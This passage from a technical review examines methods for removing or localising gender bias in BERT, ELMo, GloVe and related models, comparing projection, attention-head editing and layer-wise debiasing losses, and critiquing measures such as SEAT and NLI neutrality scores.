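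Removing gender without retraining can work if it is done near the end of the network. In *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT normally, then projected gender out of the outputs of its last two layers and the final sentence vector. On 10,824 pairs of the same kind, the share of neutral answers rose from 38% to 80%, while accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.9% to 83.7%. These are the best results from many settings, so a fresh test might show a smaller gain. The contrast with the embedding layer is still large, since projection there at test time reduced the share of neutral answers from 39.7% to 37.1%. The fine-tuned BERT apparently still had gender in its last layers that affected its answers. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) also reports that gender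 information is concentrated in the first and last layers of the models it covers.

### What happens to "he", "she" and other gendered words

Dev and colleagues applied the projection to every word, including words like "queen" that Bolukbasi and colleagues had exempted. The projection removes the direction of "he" minus "she", so the vectors for those two words become identical. Other pairs keep part of their difference, because "man" minus "woman" doesn't point in exactly the same direction as "he" minus "she". In GloVe, the main direction of a longer list of gendered pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with "he" minus "she", so a pair that differs along that main direction keeps √(1 − 0.76²) ≈ 0.65 of its original distance. In ELMo's first layer the cosine similarity was 0.60, which leaves 0.80 of the distance.

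Dev measured the gender remaining in GloVe by scoring how strongly words like "brother" and "sister" are associated with male and female reference words. Projection reduced the score from 1.845 to 0.385 when the reference words were "he" and "she", which is not far from the average of 0.001 for random words (standard deviation 0.33). The score fell only from 1.856 to 1.207 with 59 other gendered words on each side, such as "father" and "mother", and from 1.874 to 1.389 with first names.

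The inference test uses "man" and "woman", which the projection also changes. A higher neutrality score could therefore mean that the model no longer treats accountants as male, or that it has become worse at telling men from women. The second is part of the explanation for GloVe. The GloVe model gave a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" entails "A woman sold a watch" before projection, and 16% afterwards.

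RoBERTa kept more of this knowledge than the GloVe model did. Dev and colleagues tested it on pairs such as "The lady bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel", where the right answer is contradiction. With the projection in place during fine-tuning, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 90.5%, while the GloVe model's fell from 88.8% to 71.3%. RoBERTa could still usually tell "lady" from "man", so its higher neutrality score is better evidence of reduced stereotyping. They didn't run this check on BERT.

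### Wrong answers that are not stereotypes

Even the best BERT model in these experiments gave a wrong answer for 47% of the occupation pairs. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with stereotypes. If a model predicts that "The nurse is playing tennis" contradicts "The woman is playing tennis", its answer is wrong, but it doesn't reflect the stereotype that nurses are women. Such an error still counts as bias under NN and FN.

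Dev and colleagues argued that ordinary errors can't explain the low scores, because their models got almost 90% of the normal SNLI test right. Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, checked the direction of the errors. They used image captions instead of templates and fine-tuned the smaller BERT on SNLI without any debiasing:

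| Pair | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype (nurse/woman) | 82.1% | 1.7% | 16.2% |
| Goes against it (nurse/man) | 4.2% | 50.1% | 45.7% |
| Occupation with no clear stereotype (accountant/man or woman) | 36.7% | 17.5% | 45.9% |

For occupations with a clear stereotype, nearly all the errors followed the stereotype, so the original BERT's low scores largely reflect gender bias.

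But FN is less reliable for comparing models. Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained versions of BERT on data in which half the labels were wrong, and varied how many of the wrong labels followed stereotypes. FN hardly changed, because it counted both kinds of error equally. A measure that counted only stereotyped errors for these occupations correlated at 0.999 with the share of stereotyped labels. The setting was artificial and covered few occupations, but it shows that a model can become much less stereotyped without any improvement in FN. It is also possible for FN to improve without the model becoming less stereotyped. Dev and colleagues don't break down the errors that remain after projection, so it is unclear how much of the 47% is still bias.

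### Nationality and religion

The same method failed in ELMo for two other kinds of bias. Dev and colleagues paired sentences such as "The evil person crashed a car" and "The French person crashed a car", where the right answer is again neutral, and did the same for religions. In GloVe, projecting out a nationality direction raised NN from 0.713 to 0.808, and projecting out a religion direction raised it from 0.710 to 0.794. In ELMo, projection on layer 1 lowered NN from 0.698 to 0.624 for nationality and from 0.635 to 0.551 for religion. They didn't try this on BERT, which splits words like "Kosovar" into several pieces and so has no single vector for such a word.

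A poor estimate of the direction could be part of the problem. Nationality has no pair as simple as "he" and "she", and the differences between nationalities are spread over more directions. In ELMo's first layer, the second-strongest direction for nationality words was 72% as strong as the first, compared with 46% for gendered words. But Dev and colleagues tried several other ways to find the directions, including using country names, and none made ELMo more neutral overall than it was originally.

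Dev and colleagues suggest that the projection may have damaged other information in ELMo's vectors, or that layers 2 and 3 may be "(re-)introducing bias" from the context, more so for nationality and religion than for gender. If the later layers only restored the original bias, NN for nationality should return to about 0.698. It fell to 0.624, so either the later layers added more bias than there was at the start, or the projection did some other damage. These two tests also had no random control to show whether removing a random direction lowers the score too. Because Dev and colleagues looked only at the final answers, their experiments can't show whether any bias returned in layers 2 and 3.

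## Measuring bias at the embedding output and inside BERT's attention layers

In *Detecting Gender Bias in Transformer-based Models*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) measured gender bias at BERT's embedding output and at five points in each of its twelve layers. They reported much more bias at the queries and keys than at the embedding output. However, their score mixes gender bias with other things, and they applied it only to an unmodified BERT. The result therefore does not establish that most of BERT's gender bias arises after the embedding layer, or that debiasing the embedding table would achieve little.

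### Comparing attention to "he" and "she"

The sentences come from Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's original training text. Li and colleagues started with more than two million sentences and kept the 60,548 that contain pronouns of both genders and an occupation. One begins "She accompanied him on stage" and ends with her becoming a nurse.

For each sentence, they added up the attention weights from the occupation to the male pronouns (M) and to the female pronouns (F). The bias of the sentence is

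b = (M − F) / √(M² + F²)

which is positive if the occupation attends more to male pronouns and negative if it attends more to female ones. They then swapped the pronouns, so that the example begins "He accompanied her on stage", and calculated the bias again as b′. The final score is the product b × b′, and a positive product counts as gender bias.

Suppose "nurse" gives the male pronoun a weight of 0.03 and the female pronoun 0.04. Since √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, b is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The product then depends on what happens after the swap:

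| | Weight to male pronoun | Weight to female pronoun | Bias | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.2 | |
| After the swap, if the preference follows gender | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.2 | +0.04 (biased) |
| After the swap, if the preference follows position | 0.04 | 0.03 | +0.2 | −0.04 (not biased) |

The swap is a sensible control. The nurse is "she" in the original sentence and "he" in the swapped one, so a head that links "nurse" to the right person will change its preference. The product is then negative, and the head doesn't count as biased for making the correct link.

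### The detectors and what they found

An ordinary attention head uses learned matrices to turn vectors into queries and keys, which it then compares. To measure bias elsewhere, Li and colleagues ran attention on BERT's vectors at a given point, with identity matrices in place of the learned ones. Identity matrices leave vectors unchanged, so this detector compares the vector at "nurse" directly with the vectors at "he" and "she". It has twelve heads, like BERT's own attention.

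There are 61 detectors, one at the embedding output and five in every layer: at the queries (Q), the keys (K), the values (V), the averaged attention (the weighted sum of the values) and the layer's final output.

The average score was highest at the queries and keys, and much lower at the values. It was negative at the averaged attention, then rose again at the layer output. This pattern repeated from layer to layer, and the share of heads with a positive score followed a similar one. Li and colleagues concluded that the query and key matrices "introduce much more gender bias" than other parts of BERT, including the embedding layer. They plotted these results but did not tabulate the values, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

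Queries, keys, values and averaged attention are intermediate results outside the residual stream, whereas the layer output also includes the layer's input. The bias score can therefore rise between the averaged attention and the layer output even if the rest of the layer adds no bias, so the rise and fall within a layer doesn't mean that bias leaves BERT and then comes back. The relevant comparison for whether bias grows through the network is between the embedding output and the twelve layer outputs.

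### Why a high score may not mean more bias

The detector at Q compares queries with other queries, while BERT's attention compares queries with keys. Suppose the queries are (1, 0) at "nurse", (1, 0) at "she" and (0, 1) at "he", and both pronouns have the key (1, 1). The detector gets a dot product of 1 for "she" and 0 for "he", so it reports a female preference. BERT's attention gets 1 for both, so it scores the pronouns equally. The detector at K has the same problem because it compares keys with other keys.

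The score also depends on how long the vectors are. For example, weights of 0.03 and 0.04 give a product of 0.04 if the preference follows gender. Doubling the length of every vector multiplies all the dot products by four, so after softmax the ratio between the two weights rises from 1.33 to (4/3)⁴ ≈ 3.16. The bias becomes about −0.65 and the product about 0.42, ten times the original, although the directions of the vectors haven't changed. The query and key matrices can change the length of vectors, and the score doesn't correct for this, so some of the gap between the embedding output and the queries could be a difference in scale.

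A third difficulty is that a strong preference for one position can hide a gender preference. Let g = (b + b′)/2 be the part of the preference that stays the same after the swap, and p = (b − b′)/2 the part that reverses. Then

b × b′ = (g + p)(g − p) = g² − p²

With g = −0.2 and p = 0, the product is 0.04, as before. If g stays the same but p is 0.3, the product is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, and the detector reports no bias even though the gender preference is just as strong.

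This could explain the negative scores at the averaged attention. By then, the vector for "nurse" may contain information from the pronoun that refers to the nurse, which would increase p. Similarly, the embedding output could have a low score because BERT has just added a vector for each word's position. Li and colleagues don't report g and p separately, so we can't tell whether g was small or p was large at these points.

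A large g does not necessarily indicate a stereotype. Squaring g removes its sign, so "nurse" attending more to "he" in both versions of a sentence counts as much as "nurse" attending more to "she". A head that attended more to "he" for every occupation would look strongly biased. To detect stereotypes, the test would have to check whether the pronoun that gets more attention matches the stereotype for each occupation.

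### What the result implies for a debiased embedding

Li and colleagues measured bias inside an unmodified BERT, without debiasing the embedding or measuring the model's predictions. Their experiment can at most support the claim that an unmodified BERT has less bias at the embedding output than in later layers. It can't show that bias returns after debiasing.

If "he" and "she" had the same row in the embedding table, g would be zero at the first layer's queries and keys. So a gender preference there must come from a difference already in the table, which the query and key matrices can enlarge but not create.

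If the pronouns stay gendered, as they usually do, a preference can reappear. Suppose "he" is (1, 0), "she" is (−1, 0) and "nurse" is (0, 1) after projection. The dot product of "nurse" with each pronoun is zero. If a query matrix adds the two entries, the queries become 1 for "he", −1 for "she" and 1 for "nurse". A detector at Q would now show "nurse" as closer to "he" than to "she", even though the projection removed the entire gender component from "nurse". Researchers could test whether BERT's real matrices do this by running the same 61 detectors on a debiased BERT.

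The claim that the embedding output has little bias also depends on the measure. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained a classifier to tell which sentence in a pair was stereotyped and which was anti-stereotyped. Using only GPT-2 Small's token embeddings, it was right 73.4% of the time, compared with about 73% using the outputs of the model's attention heads and 50% for guessing. For gender alone, it was right 66.3% of the time using the embeddings.

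GPT-2 is a different model from BERT, and the classifier may have learned which words tend to appear in the dataset's stereotyped sentences. But by this measure, stereotypes were no easier to detect from the attention heads than from the embeddings.

### Do a few attention heads carry most of the bias?

If the attention layers do add bias and only a few heads are responsible, those heads could be edited along with the embedding. The smaller BERT has 144 heads. *Bias A-head?* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) looked for biased ones using the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), an intrinsic measure. For each stereotyped word, such as "emotional", SEAT takes the average cosine similarity with female words minus the average with male words. It then averages the results separately for female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped words and expresses the difference in standard deviations, which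 was 1.35 for the smaller BERT.

Yang and colleagues multiplied the output of each attention head by a number m, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 if the head is switched off. The head's bias score is the derivative of the absolute SEAT score with respect to m. A positive score means that lowering m slightly would reduce the measured bias. In BERT, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores. These heads appeared in all layers, but only a few had high scores.

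They then checked whether these heads respond to stereotypes in real text. They took stereotyped sentences from a Reddit forum and swapped the gendered word, for example replacing "women" with "men" in a sentence that calls women emotional. In one biased head, the normalised attention from "emotional" to the gendered word fell from 0.0167 to 0.0073. Across 500 examples, attention in the biased heads was significantly higher for the stereotyped version (p < 0.001), while the other heads showed no significant difference. Unlike Li and colleagues' score, this test accounts for the direction of the stereotype.

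Switching heads off had a modest effect. The last column gives pseudo-perplexity, which measures how badly BERT predicts hidden words, so lower is better:

| Heads switched off | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 most biased | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| Same number as "all", at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

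Switching off three of the 45 heads lowered the SEAT score more than switching off three random heads, but about 90% of the score remained, and switching off the other 42 didn't lower it further. A measure based on word probabilities gave mixed results. With all 45 heads off, the association of women with arts and men with science fell from 0.97 to 0.62, but the association of women with family and men with careers rose from 1.39 to 1.57. Yang and colleagues note that the input embeddings and feed-forward blocks may also carry bias, but didn't test either.

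*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) reports a larger improvement. Jahan swapped "he" and "she" in WinoBias sentences and measured the average gap between the probabilities BERT gave the two pronouns. Removing four gender-related directions from the outputs of 20 attention heads cut this gap from 45.97 to 19.14 percentage points, and BERT became slightly better at predicting hidden words.

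This doesn't show that the bias is located in the 20 heads. Jahan used the same dataset to choose the heads, estimate the directions and measure the gap, and didn't compare these heads with 20 random ones. The gap also includes any difference between "he" and "she", stereotyped or not. On StereoSet, a separate benchmark, the share of sentence pairs for which BERT scored the stereotyped sentence higher rose from 54.75% to 55.75%, where 50% is neutral.

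In *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) also found that a minority of heads mattered most. They trained a classifier on top of BERT and other models to recognise stereotyped sentences, including stereotypes about race and religion. They then estimated each head's Shapley value by switching heads on in random orders and averaging how much each one improved the classifier's accuracy. About 15% to 30% of the heads accounted for most of the improvement, and in BERT the most useful ones were typically in layers 9 to 12.

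The ranking was unstable, though, with correlations of only 0.10 to 0.42 between the rankings from different datasets. Ma and colleagues suggest that many heads have similar functions, so the random sampling may favour different ones each time.

A classifier may also rely on features that have little effect on the model's behaviour. In GPT-2, D'Souza found that removing about 5% of the numbers in the attention heads' outputs reduced a similar classifier's accuracy to chance. But setting the most important ones to zero while the model ran barely changed its StereoSet score, which went from 55.97 to 55.85. Ma and colleagues had more success removing whole heads, which improved a combined score for low stereotyping and good language modelling in all six of their models.

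### Evidence that bias is spread across heads

In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that no particular layer or head is responsible. They fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with six layers, to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from a short biography. The bias score was the difference between men and women in how often the model predicted an occupation, given the person's real one. It averaged 0.42 after fine-tuning on data with the original gender imbalance and 0.13 with the same amount of balanced data.

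If one layer held the bias, it should differ most between the two versions of the model. Leteno and colleagues compared the versions' attention weights and vectors layer by layer and found that no layer stood out as the source of the bias. The differences grew towards the last layers, but they were almost as large between two models fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

Their test of heads was much coarser. They switched off head 1 in every layer at once, then head 2 in every layer, and so on, which took twelve runs instead of 144. Head 3 of one layer has no special connection to head 3 of the next, so each run removed twelve unrelated heads from BERT. This test could easily miss a few strongly biased heads that causal mediation analysis could find, because that method changes individual components.

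The twelve runs differed for rare occupations with a large gender imbalance, but different heads mattered when Leteno and colleagues fine-tuned the model again. At least part of this pattern must therefore come from fine-tuning rather than the pretrained network.

In *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, Liang, Dufter and Schütze removed a gender direction from one BERT head at a time and measured how strongly the model preferred "he" or "she" in sentences that give only an occupation. The average difference between the log probabilities of the two pronouns stayed between 1.0 and 1.4, whichever head they edited. They concluded that no single head is responsible for gender.

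The same paper gives the unmodified model a score of 1.98, which would mean that editing any one of the 144 heads removes at least 29% of the bias. That is hard to believe, and the two results may come from different set-ups. The narrow range still suggests that no head matters far more than the others. Editing a whole layer made a clearer difference, and the effects were strongest in layers 7 to 10.

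Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, used an optimiser to select which blocks of weights to remove from BERT's attention heads. They froze BERT's weights, attached a gate to each block, and trained only the gates, with a loss that penalises similarity between gendered words and stereotyped words such as "doctor" and "nurse". If a few heads held most of the bias, the optimiser could have removed those heads and kept the others.

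They tried square blocks of three sizes, which are smaller than a head, and also blocks that cover an entire head's value matrix. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the ranges cover different versions of the loss:

| Version of BERT | Whole heads removed | StereoSet gender score (50 is neutral) | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 62.8 | 79.3 |
| Square blocks | 0 to 8 | 49.1 to 56.0 | 62.2 to 68.3 |
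| Entire heads | 58 to 93 | 56.0 to 58.7 | 71.3 to 74.3 |

With square blocks, the optimiser removed parts of many heads but almost no complete ones. When it could remove only entire heads, it removed 40% to 65% of them, mostly in the intermediate layers. Joniak and Aizawa took this as a sign that bias is distributed over many heads.

The fall in GLUE scores makes the StereoSet scores less impressive. A model that chose between sentences at random would also score 50 on StereoSet, and the versions with the least measured bias had lost much of their ability. Most of the square-block versions scored close to zero on a GLUE task about grammar, so some of the removed weights probably mattered more for language in general than for gender.

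These findings conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. A few of BERT's attention heads can influence a particular bias score more than the others, as Yang and colleagues found, while most of the bias remains without them. The location of the bias also varies with the measure. Ma and colleagues point to layers 9 to 12, Liang and colleagues to layers 7 to 10, and Joniak and Aizawa to the intermediate layers. Editing a few heads is therefore unlikely to remove the bias that remains after the embedding layer is debiased.

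All of these experiments on heads started from models with their original embeddings, except for one check in which Yang and colleagues applied their head scores to four versions of BERT that other researchers had already debiased. These versions had fewer biased heads than the originals, but several remained, and in three of the four, some heads that had previously reduced bias now increased it. Because the debiasing methods had changed the whole network, these results don't show what would happen after an edit to the embedding table alone.

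## Debiasing the first, the last or every layer

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, made the most direct comparison of debiasing different layers. They debiased the first layer, the last layer or all layers of five models and then measured gender bias. In BERT, debiasing the first layer lowered the main bias score at the last layer only from 1.04 to 0.88, while debiasing every layer lowered it to 0.68. Debiasing every layer usually worked best in the other models too. However, the score doesn't reliably measure how much bias remains, and a control with randomly chosen words did almost as well on some tests.

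### A loss that separates occupations from gendered words

Kaneko and Bollegala fine-tuned the whole network instead of projecting out a direction. Their training separates the vectors of gendered words, such as "she" and "man", from those of stereotyped words, such as "doctor" and "nurse". They took 53,512 sentences with a gendered word and 34,148 with a stereotyped word from a corpus of news commentary.

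Let vᵢ(a) be the average vector of the gendered word a at layer i, taken over all the sentences that contain it, and let Eᵢ(t, x) be the vector of the stereotyped word t in sentence x. The loss at layer i is

Lᵢ = Σ (vᵢ(a) · Eᵢ(t, x))²

summed over all gendered words, all stereotyped words and all their sentences. It is zero when every stereotyped word's vector is orthogonal to every gendered word's average vector, meaning that their dot product is zero.

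A second term, L_reg, preserves what the model has already learned. It sums the squared distances between the new and original vectors at every layer, for every word in the sentences that contain gendered words. Training minimises 0.2 Lᵢ + 0.8 L_reg.

Minimizing the loss removes more than gender. Suppose vectors have two entries, one for gender and one that marks words for people. "He" is (1, 1), "she" is (−1, 1) and "nurse" is (−0.3, 0.5). The dot products of "nurse" with "he" and "she" are 0.2 and 0.8, so the loss, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. Setting the gender entry of "nurse" to zero makes both dot products 0.5. "Nurse" is now equally close to "he" and "she", but the loss is still 0.5. It reaches zero only if the entry that marks "nurse" as a word for a person is also set to zero.

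The vectors at the last layer depend on all the weights below, so a debiasing loss there can change any of them, including the embedding table. The first layer's vectors don't depend on the later blocks, so if the debiasing loss applies only to that layer, L_reg alone trains those blocks, and it trains them to reproduce the original vectors. Debiasing the first layer is therefore the closest of the three options to editing the embedding table and leaving the rest of the network alone.

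Kaneko and Bollegala applied the loss either to the stereotyped word alone (token-level debiasing) or to every word in its sentence (sentence-level debiasing). They found that token-level debiasing worked better overall, and the results below use it unless stated otherwise.

### The Sentence Encoder Association Test

The main bias score is SEAT, which Yang and colleagues also used to look for biased attention heads. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from a test for static embeddings by putting single words into simple sentences, such as "This is Katie" and "There is love", and comparing the model's vectors for whole sentences. SEAT-6 tests whether male names are closer to career words and female names to family words. SEAT-7 tests how gender is associated with mathematics and the arts, and SEAT-8 tests how it is associated with science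 and the arts.

In SEAT-6, each name gets a value s, its average cosine similarity with the career sentences minus its average with the family sentences. The score d is the gap between the male and female averages of s, measured in standard deviations. Suppose two male names have s = 0.10 and 0.06, and two female names have s = 0.02 and −0.02. The averages are 0.08 and 0, the standard deviation of all four values is about 0.052, and d is about 1.55. A score of zero means no measured association, and a negative score means an association against the stereotype.

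If debiasing made all four values of s ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.55. So a score that falls from 1.04 to 0.88 doesn't mean that 85% of the bias is left.

The significance test also cannot detect a strong association in the opposite direction. It reassigns the names to two groups at random and counts how often the new groups give a higher score than the real ones, so a strongly negative score can never be significant.

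May and colleagues themselves warn that SEAT can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. They expected SEAT-7 and SEAT-8 to give similar results, since both contrast the arts with a technical field. But for the larger version of BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14. Yarrabelly and colleagues conclude that SEAT isn't an effective measure of bias in BERT.

### BERT's scores after debiasing

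Kaneko and Bollegala measured these scores at the last layer of the smaller BERT. Asterisks mark significant bias (p < 0.01), and the last column is the average score on five language-understanding tasks:

| Debiased layer | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04* | 0.18 | 0.81* | 75.8 |
| First | 0.88* | 0.33 | 0.86* | 75.0 |
| Last | 1.02* | −1.18 | 0.47* | 75.2 |
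| All | 0.68* | −0.09 | 0.60* | 74.9 |
| All, random words | 1.16* | −0.08 | −0.29 | 75.9 |

Debiasing the first layer slightly lowered the SEAT-6 score and slightly raised the other two. We would expect this if the later layers had gender associations of their own. But Kaneko and Bollegala don't report the first layer's score after debiasing, so we can't tell whether bias came back in the later layers or whether the training left much of it in the first layer.

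Debiasing the last layer barely changed that layer's own SEAT-6 score. One possible reason is that the training used gendered words such as "she" and "woman", while SEAT-6 uses first names. *What Changed?* (2022) suggests that a similar mismatch is one reason some other debiasing methods don't lower SEAT scores. The SEAT-7 score of −1.18 is also a problem because it is farther from zero than any of the original model's scores, though the one-sided test doesn't count it as bias.

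For the random control, Kaneko and Bollegala mixed the gendered and stereotyped words, drew both groups from the mixture at random, and debiased all layers. This left one significant bias in BERT, while each of the three real versions left two. But the SEAT-6 score rose to 1.16, so the choice of words did matter for that test. The control is also partly related to gender, because a random draw will separate some gendered words from some stereotyped ones.

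SEAT-6 may itself be too favourable to the method, because they used development data from SEAT-6 to choose the training settings.

### The other four models

The next table gives SEAT-6 at the last layer, with the average over all layers in brackets where Kaneko and Bollegala report it:

| Model | Original | First layer | Last layer | All layers | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04 | 0.88 (0.52) | 1.02 (0.56) | 0.68 (0.44) | 1.16 |
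| RoBERTa | 1.21 | 1.15 (0.69) | 1.17 (0.73) | 0.51 (0.59) | 1.39 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26 | 1.19 (0.90) | 1.11 (0.88) | 0.70 (0.66) | 1.35 |
| ALBERT | 0.30 | 0.09 (0.54) | 0.83 (1.15) | 0.16 (0.46) | 0.41 |
| ELECTRA | 0.16 | 0.31 (0.28) | 0.55 (0.34) | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.43 |

RoBERTa and DistilBERT followed the same pattern as BERT. Debiasing only the first or only the last layer made little difference, but debiasing every layer roughly halved the score.

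ELECTRA is an exception. Its original score was the lowest of the five, and every kind of debiasing raised it. In ALBERT, debiasing the first layer gave the lowest score at the last layer, 0.09. But ALBERT uses the same weights in all twelve layers, so training the first layer changes every later one too. ALBERT therefore can't show what happens when the later layers are left unchanged. On SEAT-8, however, ALBERT scored 0.97 after first-layer debiasing, compared with 0.18 after all-layer debiasing.

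The sentence-level loss is another exception. With it, BERT's SEAT-6 score was 0.94 after debiasing the first layer and 1.13 after debiasing all layers.

Debiasing every layer does better more consistently when results are averaged over layers. It gave the lowest average in all five models on SEAT-6, and in 11 of 15 cases across the three tests. Kaneko and Bollegala concluded that debiasing only some layers isn't enough, even in DistilBERT, which has only six layers.

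But they don't give averages for the original models, so we can't tell how much any method improved the models. BERT's averages of 0.52, 0.56 and 0.44 are also close together, with no repeated runs to show how much they vary by chance. Positive and negative scores can cancel in an average. On SEAT-7, BERT had its lowest average, 0.12, after debiasing only the last layer, partly because the −1.18 at that layer offset positive scores at other layers.

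### The cost to other abilities

BERT lost little on the five language-understanding tasks, but RoBERTa's average fell from 80.6 to 68.7 when Kaneko and Bollegala debiased every layer. On one inference task, where guessing gives about 50%, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 53.8%.

Removing gender doesn't explain this damage, because it also occurred in the random control. RoBERTa's average fell to 66.5 in the control and to 68.8 after debiasing only the first layer. ALBERT's average fell similarly, from 79.2 to 67.5 after debiasing and to 66.7 in the control. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

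The damage also makes some of the bias scores harder to interpret. In the random control, RoBERTa's SEAT-7 score fell from 1.34 to 0.40 and its SEAT-8 score from 1.01 to 0.39, so a damaged model can look less biased on these tests without targeted debiasing. The fall in SEAT-6 is better evidence, because the random control raised that score to 1.39 while the debiasing method lowered it to 0.51.

### What "first layer" means

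Kaneko and Bollegala's "first layer" is probably the output of the first transformer block, but they don't say whether they mean that or the embedding output. They number the layers from 1 to N and count 12 for BERT and 6 for DistilBERT, which matches the number of transformer blocks in each model. However, they also describe the earlier projection on BERT's input vectors as debiasing "Layer 1", and *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Dev's dissertation, uses "first layer" for the input layer.

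If "first layer" means the embedding output, the experiment tests debiasing the embedding fairly directly, because the loss could change only the embedding parameters. After this debiasing, BERT's last layer still had significant bias on SEAT-6 and SEAT-8.

If "the first layer" means the first block, training could change the block's attention and feed-forward weights as well as the embedding table. It could even have left gender in the table and changed the block's weights to cancel it. Yet training had little effect at the last layer, which suggests that changing the table alone wouldn't achieve much either. This doesn't prove it, because the loss only penalises large dot products, while a projection removes a gender component completely.

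### Comparison with projecting gender out of the input

Kaneko and Bollegala also compared their method with the projection that Dev and colleagues applied to BERT's input vectors during both fine-tuning and testing. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and used the same kind of inference test, in which "neutral" is always the right answer. All figures are percentages:

| BERT | NN | FN | T:0.7 | Accuracy on MultiNLI |
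|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3 | 96.4 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| Input projection | 85.5 | 97.3 | 88.3 | 80.8 |
| All layers | 87.8 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 80.7 |
| All layers, random words | 85.8 | 96.4 | 87.0 | 80.5 |

Debiasing every layer gave the highest average probability of "neutral" (NN), and debiasing the input projection gave the highest share of neutral answers (FN). Both scored better than the original model on all three measures and lost almost no accuracy.

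The random control weakens both results. It raised NN by 3.5 points, slightly more than the input projection did, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training or chance differences between fine-tuning runs. Debiasing every layer was only 2.0 points better than the control. The comparison also may not have used the same size of BERT throughout, because Kaneko and Bollegala mention the larger BERT for the input projection and the smaller one for their own method.

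These figures can't be compared with those of Dev and colleagues because the two studies used different training data (SNLI and MultiNLI) and separately generated test pairs. Dev and colleagues found an NN of 42.1% for the original BERT and 51.6% after projection. The original BERT here scored 82.3%, far above their debiased model.

Training data can't explain the whole gap between the studies. *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on SNLI, as Dev and colleagues had, and reported an NN of 79.9%. Different test pairs or fine-tuning settings may explain the rest. That gap is several times larger than the effect of any debiasing method, so only comparisons within one study are meaningful.

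He et al. also tested Kaneko and Bollegala's method, averaging over three runs. NN rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, which supports the original finding. But the share of StereoSet items for which BERT preferred the stereotype fell only from 60.3% to 59.4%, and on CrowS-Pairs, a similar test with 266 gender examples, it rose from 57.3% to 58.0%. BERT's average on eight language-understanding tasks fell from 81.8 to 79.4, a larger drop than in the original experiments.

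### Projecting gender out of BERT's last layers

Dawkins and colleagues compared locations near the end of BERT, using projections that leave its weights unchanged. They started with the final sentence vector and then added one location at a time:

- the vector at the marker that opens every text, after layer 12, from which BERT computes the sentence vector
- the vectors of all words after layer 11
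- the queries, keys and values of all twelve attention heads in layer 11

They estimated a separate gender direction for each place from pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. The attention block alone required 36 directions. In some versions they used a soft projection, which removes only part of the gender component. If a direction explained 60% of the variance between the paired sentences, the soft projection removed 60% of the component along it.

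To measure intrinsic bias, Dawkins and colleagues used BERT's ability to judge whether one sentence can follow another. After "My mother was wearing a polka dot dress", BERT gave a probability of 0.9986 to a sentence about her baking all day and 0.0253 to one about her going back to school. For a father in polka dot pants, the probabilities were 0.9930 and 0.9888. The bias of this example is the difference between the two preferences for baking:

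s = (0.9986 − 0.0253) − (0.9930 − 0.9888) = 0.969

The overall score, called Strength, is the average of s over the most biased 10% of examples.

Their extrinsic measure used the occupation test from Dev and colleagues. The score was the share of neutral answers multiplied by parity, the share of occupations for which BERT gave the same answer for a man and a woman. The original BERT scored only 0.0375, because 38% of its answers were neutral and parity was 9.8%.

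The table gives the best result at each stage. Each row includes the projections in the rows above it, and the last column gives ordinary SNLI accuracy for the version with the best fairness score:

| Projection added at | Versions tried | Strength (lower is better) | Fairness score (higher is better) | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.307 | 0.038 | 88.9% |
| Sentence vector | 2 | 0.308 | 0.123 | 84.6% |
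| Layer 12 | 8 | 0.288 | 0.137 | 86.8% |
| Layer 11, all words | 32 | 0.247 | 0.649 | 83.7% |
| Layer 11, attention | 32 | 0.194 | 0.412 | 84.8% |

The best place to debias depended on the measure. Adding projections inside the attention block gave the lowest Strength, 37% below the original. Stopping at the word vectors after layer 11 gave by far the best fairness score, with parity at 81%. Across 76 models, Strength and the fairness score had almost no correlation (0.04, p = 0.73).

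The timing of BERT's comparisons could plausibly explain the large jump at layer 11. BERT has to compare the occupation in one sentence with "man" or "woman" in the other. By the end of layer 12, it may already have turned a mismatch into evidence for "contradiction" that no longer lies along a gender direction. A projection after layer 11 is early enough to change the comparisons made in layer 12.

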